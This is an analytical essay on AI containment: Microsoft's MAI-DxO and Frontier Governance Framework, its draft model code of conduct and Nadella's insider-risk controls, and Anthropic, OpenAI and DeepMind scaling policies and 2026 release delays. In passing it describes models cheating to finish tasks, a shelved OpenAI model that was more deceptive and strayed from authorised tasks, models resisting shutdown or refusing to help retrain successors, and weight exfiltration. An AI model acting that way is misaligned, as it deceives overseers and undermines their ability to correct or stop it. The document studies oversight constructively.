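Suleyman's summary in the essay overstates MAI-DxO's advantage over doctors. He writes that the system reached 85% accuracy, while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and need many more expensive tests. But 20% was the doctors' average, and the best doctor scored 41%. The version that reached 85% also cost more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. A cheaper version, which was right about 80% of the time, did beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost.

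The comparison also disadvantaged the doctors, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They could not use search engines or other online sources, partly because the answers were online, and they attempted only the 56 most recent cases. None of the 304 patients was healthy, so nobody knows how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Still, these problems can't easily explain away a gap of about 60 points.

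The more important fact for containment is that MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one general-purpose language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and a fifth checks the others' work for consistency. They debate until they agree on what to do next. Nori and colleagues did not retrain the model. They developed the instructions mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then found that the same instructions also improved models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, by 11 percentage points on average.

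MAI-DxO does a narrow job but has broad abilities. Most of its skill comes from the general model underneath, o3, which scored within seven points of the best version on its own. Nori and colleagues attribute the results to the breadth of such models, which they credit with a "polymathic ability to reason across specialties" that no single doctor could match. That explanation is nearly the opposite of the argument for narrow systems.

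One case suggests why breadth helps. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered what the patient might have swallowed on the ward and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total of $795. Asking about hand sanitiser takes some medical knowledge and some idea of what a person desperate for alcohol might do, so a model with only narrow medical knowledge might not have thought of it.

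MAI-DxO offers some support for limits on autonomy. It can only ask questions, order tests and name a disease, and in a real hospital a doctor could review each of these before it affected the patient. Confirming a diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it, as the hand sanitiser case shows, so a doctor could usefully supervise a system that was much better at diagnosis than she was. This is the old idea of boxing an AI and allowing it only a few chosen kinds of output, and it sacrifices little usefulness here because the job needs no others. In jobs like this, people may well be able to control a system more capable than themselves.

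But that box limits only the product. A customer who reached the same o3 another way could have it write software or give advice on anything else, so whoever runs the model still has to contain it. Nori and colleagues did not build a system with strong medical abilities and few others. Seeing whether such a system diagnosed patients about as well would be a better test of Suleyman's claim.

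## How has Microsoft put containment into practice?

MAI-DxO's design limits only one product. A company also needs rules for every model it trains, and Suleyman has led AI development at two companies that promised to follow such rules. The first was Inflection AI, which he founded with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' profits. This structure is a modest version of the book's fifth step, on new kinds of company.

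Inflection also joined the White House commitments of July 2023, which carried no penalties for companies that broke them. The seven companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to publish what their models could and could not do.

In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. The public benefit duty applied to Inflection's directors, so it did not carry over to Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, when the people who knew how to build the models moved there.

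### A limit that came from a contract

For Suleyman's first year and a half at Microsoft, the firmest limit on the company's models was contractual, not a safety measure. Fortune (2025) reported that a deal with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. He announced the superintelligence team after the restriction ended in late 2025.

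OpenAI presumably wanted the cap to hold back a competitor, but it had two features that most safety promises lack. The cap was a number, so Microsoft could tell when it was about to exceed it. Another company also had a reason to object if Microsoft did, and could sue for breach of contract.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's main safety rules for its most advanced models are in a frontier safety framework, meaning a company's published rules that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* grew out of voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made in May 2024. The first version came out in February 2025, and Microsoft revised it a year later. It now tracks five capabilities:

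- helping people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- helping people carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks;
- doing expert-level work without help, including AI research;
- undermining human control, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a deployed model;
- distorting what people believe or do on a large scale.

Microsoft added the last two in 2026.

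Microsoft begins a review by screening any model that falls under the frontier rules of the European Union, California or New York. It also screens any model that it has fine-tuned, or trained further, using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original is another company's model and its training computation is undisclosed, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations. The screening uses general tests of skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft runs it during training, after training and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months.

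Testing during training is the best feature of this scheme, because a promise to stop is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time. The cutoff for fine-tuning is less reassuring. It is a sensible way to catch new abilities, which usually take a lot of computing power to produce, but researchers have removed models' safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount. A fine-tuned model could therefore become much more dangerous without triggering a new screening.

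If a model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft tests it for the dangerous capabilities themselves. The testers try to get the most out of it, for example by giving it tools or training it for the task, because a determined attacker would do the same. They then rate each capability low, medium, high or critical. The upper two ratings require roughly the following:

| Capability | High | Critical |
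|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with a general science education with a known one | Meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or a much easier path to a known one for someone with little skill |
| Cyberattacks | Meaningful help to a fairly unskilled attacker with a highly destructive attack | The same for major vulnerabilities and an unskilled attacker, or new methods that let experts defeat hardened targets |
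| Autonomy | Several days' worth of general work done alone, or nearly all coding at an expert's level | AI research fully automated at a fraction of the labour cost |
| Loss of control | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |
| Manipulation | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium risk with its ordinary safeguards. A high or critical rating requires further review and stronger protection. At the high level, Microsoft encrypts the model's weights, limits who can access them, and has people try to steal them to test these defenses. These measures should stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees. For the critical level, Microsoft says security practices need more work, and it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building.

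Limiting bandwidth is a good containment measure because model weights are very large files. Copying one terabyte over a one-megabit-per-second connection would take about three months. The delay would hinder a thief and a model trying to copy itself equally.

Most of the other safeguards target customers who misuse a model. Microsoft trains models to refuse harmful requests, monitors for abuse, and sometimes releases a model to trusted users first. It then rates the model again, and the new ratings must be low or medium.

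This works well for weapons, because a model that reliably refuses to help is less useful to a terrorist. It is harder to apply to autonomy, because a model that can do several days of work by itself can still do so after Microsoft adds safeguards, unless Microsoft makes it worse at its job. On a strict reading, Microsoft could never release such a model, which would rule out much of what AI companies most want to sell. Microsoft would have a strong commercial reason to prefer a looser reading, which is possible because the testers may also consider protections outside the model, such as limits on what it can access.

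### Who decides, and can they stop?

The executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy. Staff must first argue that the risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation are good enough.

Outside experts sometimes take part, but Microsoft's own experts, who are independent of the team that built the model, decide whether to involve them. Even then, the outsiders' role may be limited to reviewing tests that Microsoft ran. Alongside the White House commitments, Microsoft (2023) made a stronger promise that independent outsiders would red-team any new, highly capable model it trained (attack it to find weaknesses) before release. Microsoft may still do this every time, but the framework does not commit it to doing so. More recently, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency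 Report 2026* (2026) announced stronger reviews before release, which is welcome, although the company is describing its own reviews.

Under the framework, if Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods can do so. Because this covers development as well as release, it is about as strict as the pledge Suleyman made to Bloomberg in December 2025. It is also harder to disregard, since it is a written policy rather than a statement in an interview.

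Its weakness is its treatment of loss of control, the capability that matters most for containment. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for this risk and how much of it to accept. The problem is difficult, but until Microsoft sets a threshold, nobody can use a test result to show that the pause must begin. The definition also covers only a model that people can no longer control "when deployed", so it might not cover a model that broke into another company's network while its makers were still testing it.

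### A code of conduct for models

The framework sets out what Microsoft's staff should do. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a second document, the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers how its models should behave. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and will guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond.

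Herrera reported that the code contains a chain of command and a set of constraints. The chain of command determines whose instructions a model follows when, for example, a user asks for something its developer has forbidden. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters story, lists three of the requirements: a Microsoft model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. Models also may not hide their reasoning, Bishop (2026) noted in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

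Suleyman told Reuters that the draft had taken five to six months and that the public would have six weeks to comment. Some questions were still open, such as how a model should treat a person in a sensitive state. He said Microsoft would train its models on the code once the comments were in.

This makes the code a form of alignment by Suleyman's own distinction, because Microsoft will use it to shape how a model tends to behave, not to restrict what the model can do. It relies on what Suleyman in January called "asking nicely". For example, a power switch that the model cannot reach would be containment, but the code's rule on shutdown is alignment because it relies on training the model to accept being switched off. If that training fails, the code provides no other way to turn the model off.

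It may still be very valuable, because it can make containment easier. A prisoner who doesn't want to leave is easier to guard, and people can monitor a model better if it explains itself in words.

The rule that any breach counts as failure is aimed at models that cheat or break into things to finish a task. Suppose Microsoft gives a model in training one point for completing a hard task and nothing if it catches the model breaking the code. An honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and an attempt that breaks the code succeeds 90% of the time. If Microsoft catches a fraction *p* of the breaches, honest attempts average 0.2 points and cheating attempts average 0.9 × (1 − *p*). Honesty scores higher only if *p* is above about 78%. With weaker monitoring, training would reward the model for breaking the code. Even a rule about the model's character therefore depends on close outside monitoring.

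The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, not the ones it hosts for other developers, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. This is a big exception because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. The framework exempts hosted models too, unless Microsoft fine-tunes them heavily. Microsoft can't retrain another developer's model, but it could refuse to host one that fails its tests.

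### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic also trains its models on a written document, called Claude's constitution, but it disagrees with Microsoft about what such a document should tell a model about itself. Microsoft's code says that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Suleyman called Anthropic's approach "really, really dangerous".

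Three months later he gave his reasons at length. The argument of Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic trains Claude on text suggesting that it may be conscious and may deserve moral consideration.
2. Claude learns to speak and act accordingly.
3. A system trained in this way will act as if it is entitled to freedoms and protections.
4. So people will find it much harder to control, and perhaps impossible.

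None of these steps depends on whether Claude is conscious. A model with no inner life could still learn to behave like someone defending their rights, so anyone who worries about control should take the argument seriously.

Suleyman also argues that Claude's remarks about its own possible consciousness are not evidence of anything, because Anthropic trained it to make them. This is a good point, but it applies equally to Microsoft, because a model trained on a code that describes the model as not conscious will deny being conscious, and that denial will be no better as evidence.

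He is less convincing on consciousness itself. He states flatly that AIs are not conscious, but he argues that consciousness may arise only in living things and concedes that the science is not settled. That supports saying that AIs are probably not conscious, and someone could agree with that and still think a few easy precautions are sensible.

In passages that Suleyman quotes from its constitution, Anthropic says it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", a being whose interests matter morally, and considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". Anthropic also writes that Claude "should not undermine humans' ability to oversee and correct its values and behavior". It wants Claude to put this even above ethics for now, because current models can make mistakes or hold harmful beliefs. Microsoft and Anthropic therefore want much the same thing on human correction, although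 only Anthropic tells its model that it might matter morally.

They differ more over refusal. The constitution, as Constantin reported, invites Claude to "act as a conscientious objector and refuse to help us". Suleyman dislikes the term "conscientious objector" because of its legal and historical weight. The effect on containment depends mainly on what the model refuses to do. If Claude refuses to write something, its makers can still switch it off or retrain it. But if a model's makers had come to depend on it to help retrain its successor, its refusal to do that work would start to interfere with correction.

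Anthropic has also acted on its uncertainty. It held a "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3, and gave it a blog. *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* (Harkness, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company banned users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. None of these steps stops Anthropic from shutting a model down, but Suleyman worries about what models learn from them. He has since said that Microsoft will adopt no comparable protections and that he will oppose them for as long as he has his job, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*.

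Researchers could test whether Suleyman is right about control. They could take two copies of one model, train one on Anthropic's passages about moral status and the other on Microsoft's denial, and count how often each evades monitoring or resists shutdown. Suleyman writes that it is "easy to see" how a model trained in Anthropic's way would act as if it had rights, but a prediction can be easy to imagine and still be wrong. He is also not a neutral judge, since Microsoft is an investor in Anthropic and pays for its models, and Constantin notes that Suleyman said in June that he wanted to "eliminate" those payments.

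Suleyman's alarm in this dispute makes the most sense if he expects that containment will sometimes fail and that the outcome will then depend heavily on the goals the model has learned. If people could contain a model whatever it believed about itself, its beliefs about its rights would pose little threat to their control.

### Models as insider risks

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), asks how to use a model safely without trusting it. He sets alignment aside as a hard problem and calls for "an engineering approach to containment and governance".

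Nadella wants companies to treat every AI model, including open-weight models, the way they already treat insider risks. An insider risk is somebody with legitimate access to an organisation's systems who might make a mistake, turn against it or fall under someone else's control. To manage this risk, companies give each employee an identity, limit what that employee can open or approve, and keep records of what happens. Nadella's reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can err or be compromised, and he does not think models are necessarily malicious.

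The central requirement is that the controls sit outside the model. Nadella takes this from a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent can only propose a payment. A separate, much simpler program checks that the supplier is on an approved list, that the amount is under $5,000 and that the agent has made fewer than 20 payments that day. It records the decision where the agent cannot edit it. Even if a forged invoice fools the agent, the company can lose less than $100,000 a day, and it does not need to understand the model's reasoning to enforce that limit.

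Nadella also wants an emergency brake that lets an authorised person always pause or shut down a model mid-task. He says companies should assume from the start that the model is compromised. He would let models check each other's work but warns against relying on this, because it could leave a company with one opaque system monitoring another. He insists that models show their reasoning but concedes that nobody yet knows how to ensure that this reasoning is faithful, which weakens one of the main rules in Microsoft's own code.

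This is the most straightforward case for containment, in the sense of limiting a system, that anyone at Microsoft has made. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) describes Nadella repeating the argument at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November, where he asked for an identity, permissions and an audit trail for every agent. These measures are practical, and a bank could start on them immediately.

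The comparison with employees has limits. The prospect of prison deters most employees who might be tempted to steal from the company, but a model may have no such fear. Employees also work at human speed, while a company may run thousands of agents that act faster than anyone can read the records. Hard limits like the one on payments still work under these conditions, but an emergency brake works only if a person notices the problem in time to pull it.

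Nadella's plan protects the organisations that use AI better than it protects everyone else. He writes, correctly, that a model provider's assurances do not relieve users of responsibility, but this position also moves much of the work from the companies that build models to their customers. Microsoft sells those customers the security and identity software they would need. His controls also do nothing about an open-weight model that somebody runs without them.

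### What Microsoft launched in 2026

Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that when Suleyman announced the superintelligence team, Microsoft said it would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Humanist Superintelligence was supposed to consist of systems that tend to stay within one domain. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page, published with the draft, displays the company's latest models, which makes the two easy to compare.

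Three of the five models are narrow. MAI-Transcribe-2 turns speech into text, MAI-Voice-2 produces speech, and MAI-Image-2.6 makes pictures. They can do harm, for example when a fraudster uses a convincing fake voice, but none is likely to escape from a data centre. Software companies sold specialised products like these long before anyone talked about humanist AI.

The other two models are broader. Microsoft describes MAI-Thinking-1 as a reasoning model for complex problems and advertises its results on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is an agent that helps programmers in GitHub Copilot and VS Code, two of Microsoft's coding tools. Neither model is limited to a domain narrow enough to make it much easier to contain, so Microsoft has kept its promise mainly for the models that needed containment least.

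None of the five is devoted to medicine or clean energy, two of the areas Suleyman used to explain the idea in 2025. This may be only because such systems take longer to build.

The way Microsoft sells these models is also weak evidence of restraint. Microsoft advertises MAI-Thinking-1 for "competitive reasoning" at a "mid-weight price", not as the most capable model in the world. A company that puts control ahead of capability might do this, but so might one that could not legally train a very large model until late 2025 and is still catching up. The two explanations will be easier to tell apart once Microsoft is able to build one of the most capable models in the world and has to decide whether to do it.

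### Applying the four-part test

Here is how Microsoft's rules do on the four-part test:

| Rule | Trigger | Measure | Independent checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2023 promise on testing | The release of a new, highly capable model | Red-teaming before release | Outside experts, whom Microsoft picks | None |
| The framework, for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | A high or critical rating | Stronger security and safeguards, or a pause if they are not enough | None guaranteed; Microsoft's executives decide | None, unless a law supplies one |
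| The framework, for loss of control | Not yet defined | A pause | None guaranteed | None, unless a law supplies one |
| The draft code of conduct | Training a Microsoft model from 2027 | Training it to accept shutdown and show its reasoning | None that Suleyman has described | A breach counts against the model, not the company |
| Nadella's controls | Giving a model access to important systems | Permissions, records and an emergency brake | Independent of the model, but not necessarily of the company | None |

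None of them passes. The measures are mostly good, and some are better than anything in the book's ten steps. The triggers are clear enough for about half the dangers. But Microsoft does almost all the checking itself, and its own rules set no penalty for a wrong answer. The old contract with OpenAI came closer to passing, because another company had a reason to enforce it.

The emergency brake would be the easiest part to fix. An inspector could arrive unannounced, choose a model in the middle of a long task, order a shutdown, and publish how long it took and whether anything kept running. The inspector would not need to see the weights or understand the model's goals, so Microsoft would have little reason to object that the test would expose its secrets. A threshold for loss of control will be much harder to write. Without one, Microsoft could build the system that Suleyman says nobody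 should build without breaking any promise in its framework.

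## Do other AI companies' safety rules amount to containment?

In September 2023, the month *The Coming Wave* came out, Anthropic promised to stop training any model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards, some of which it called "containment measures". Suleyman made a similar but much less precise promise for Microsoft more than two years later. Anthropic has since made most of its own promise depend on what its competitors do.

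### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy put a chess program at AI Safety Level 1, or ASL-1. It put Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help.

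Deployment measures dealt with harm from the use of a model by customers or Anthropic's own staff. At ASL-3 they included attacks by expert testers, automatic detection of misuse, and records of all internal use. Containment measures dealt with the risks of "merely possessing" a powerful model, since somebody might steal it or it might escape. Anthropic had to have the containment measures ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, and the deployment measures before anyone used one.

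This meaning of containment is narrower than the one in Suleyman's glossary. It covers limits on a single system and the part of the spread problem that comes from theft. At ASL-3 it was nearly all about theft, because Anthropic thought such a model would be unlikely to get past even simple security. Security was supposed to make criminals and terrorists unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and to make stealing them expensive for governments.

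Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in its "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to reach the same ability without better training methods. The tests were meant to trigger an alarm while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model just missed triggering the alarm, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next test. It would then still need 1.5 times as much (6 ÷ 4) to become dangerous, so Anthropic could stop in time.

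After an alarm, the procedure was as follows:

1. If the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause and check for a false alarm.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
4. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

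The alarm for autonomy was set to go off if a model passed half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. One of the five sample tasks was to write a worm that spread copies of an AI agent to badly protected computers.

Anthropic also wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk would not make it "acceptable for ours to" do so.

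On paper, this rule came close to requiring containment before building. Its weakness was that Anthropic's own staff ran the tests and its board could amend the policy. Anthropic mentioned outside audits only as a guess about what ASL-4 might need.

### What later versions changed

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained the company's promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It renamed the containment measures a "Security Standard", which described protections against theft more accurately. If a model passed the autonomy test, Anthropic would now test it further but would no longer automatically strengthen safeguards, because the company had decided that the original bar was too low to justify them.

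At the same time, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area staff had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin. The lapses were minor, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But it dealt with the late tests by extending the interval to six months, and with the missing margin by dropping the requirement, since nobody could measure such a margin with confidence. The second change is more worrying because Anthropic needed the margin to be able to stop in time.

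Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define each level's dangers before training models at the level below. In May, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Later that month, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

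The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the stricter industry standard alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be true, but Anthropic ruled out this excuse in 2023.

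Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that had helped to double the pace of AI progress. Doubling is a high bar, because if effective scale normally grew ninefold each year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

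- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained", or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic could still pause then but has not promised to, even though it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, would have to approve any decision to go ahead that relied heavily on competitors' actions.

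*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February rewrite, mainly criticizes Anthropic for being "no longer committed to not releasing potentially unsafe models" if someone else releases one first. It reports that many close observers regard this as a broken promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* gives the company's reason as everyone else "blazing ahead". The first policy had always allowed the board to make changes, so Anthropic could drop its central promise without violating the policy.

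### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

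| Rules | Trigger | Safeguard | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A test suggests that a model is near the next safety level | Security before more training; protection against misuse before use | Anthropic's staff, who report to its board | Training stops |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model can automate AI research, and competitors are either behind or careful | A strong argument that the risk is contained | The chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes with outside review | A delay, which can end if Anthropic loses its lead |
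| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" or "Critical" rating | At High, safeguards before deployment; at Critical, during development too | An internal group advises and OpenAI's leaders decide | No deployment at High without safeguards; development halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Security against theft, and a safety case before launch | Google's internal governance bodies | No launch until they accept the safety case |

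OpenAI's rule for a Critical rating is the closest remaining equivalent of Anthropic's original promise, because it applies during development. Google DeepMind also reviews large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research, which covers part of the period between training a model and selling it. But both companies, like Microsoft, leave the decision to their own staff.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the decision publicly. Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them.

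Each of these clauses is reasonable by itself, but together they are fragile. Suppose five companies lead the field, and each has an independent 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without good safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. That release would give the other four a reason to relax their rules.

### The models that companies held back in 2026

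In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

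OpenAI refused to release a finished model over deception. Deception was not one of the three dangers that OpenAI tracked in its 2025 framework, so the standard that stopped the release was probably newer. That is one argument for letting companies change their rules, because here the change made them stricter. But the standard applied to release, and OpenAI had already built the model.

Anthropic intervened at an earlier stage of development. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and might extend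 the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing release does not stop Anthropic from using a new model itself, but a third measure partly limits that use. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants legislators to require a longer wait.

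Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Earlier in November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) had reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its shares began trading, so the policy may have had some influence on the delay. Public pressure may also have contributed. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

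In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a more general reason for slowing down, which is that AI is overtaking people in one field after another. He opposes a full pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### How much time the delays bought

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks using existing models to find better methods, which the postponed run can then use.

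The 14-day wait matters more because it would apply to each new model. The estimates below assume that the wait remains in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
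| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that a wait has a limited effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their estimate is not independent of Lifland's. If that model is wrong about how quickly AI will speed up research, both estimates are wrong.

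The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was less patient. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Fourteen days for each would total 84 days.

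The critics are right that these measures gain very little time, even by Amodei's own standard. According to Gould and Bostock, he argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But the training delay also gives Anthropic time to improve its security. Nolan reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. If they make the weights much harder to steal before the new model exists, the delay will have been useful even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. Better containment of one model is a modest benefit, but it is what Anthropic's first policy was designed to achieve.

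### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2023, Suleyman and Bhaskar wanted outside audits of AI companies, and in late 2026 two of the largest began letting outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, would have access much like employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

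A month later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Giving outsiders an employee's access is a large improvement on earlier practice. An outsider who only receives a company's report has to trust the company's choice of evidence. Someone with an employee's access can read internal discussions, question the engineers who ran a test, and notice if a safeguard described in a report was switched off for a week. The company would also find it much harder to hide an embarrassing result.

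Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits their access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic also thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for substantial advice on its first Responsible Scaling Policy. METR is still a reasonable choice because few other organisations know as much about the work, but this history shows how hard it is to find the neutral evaluator that Suleyman said he was looking for.

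Anthropic's written policy is weaker than this arrangement. It requires a full outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted the public version too heavily for readers to judge it. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, but they may receive the report up to a week after the board does. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments could come 37 days after the board saw the report. By then the executives would already have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete such reviews before the board's own.

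Evaluators could also help when a company's promises depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic will match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, but it cannot check OpenAI's internal practices itself. METR now has people in both companies. If both let it publish a simple statement on whether each was following its own rules, the companies would have less reason to assume the worst about each other. METR could not say anything useful about a company that denied it access.

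### Can a company bind itself?

The main objection to all these rules is that a company can rewrite them when they become burdensome. Anthropic's history supports this. It extended a testing interval after missing one, gave up a safety margin it could not measure, and dropped its unconditional promise to pause soon after admitting that it was struggling to rule out a dangerous capability. It may have had good reasons each time, but a rule is supposed to restrain people especially when they think they have good reasons to ignore it.

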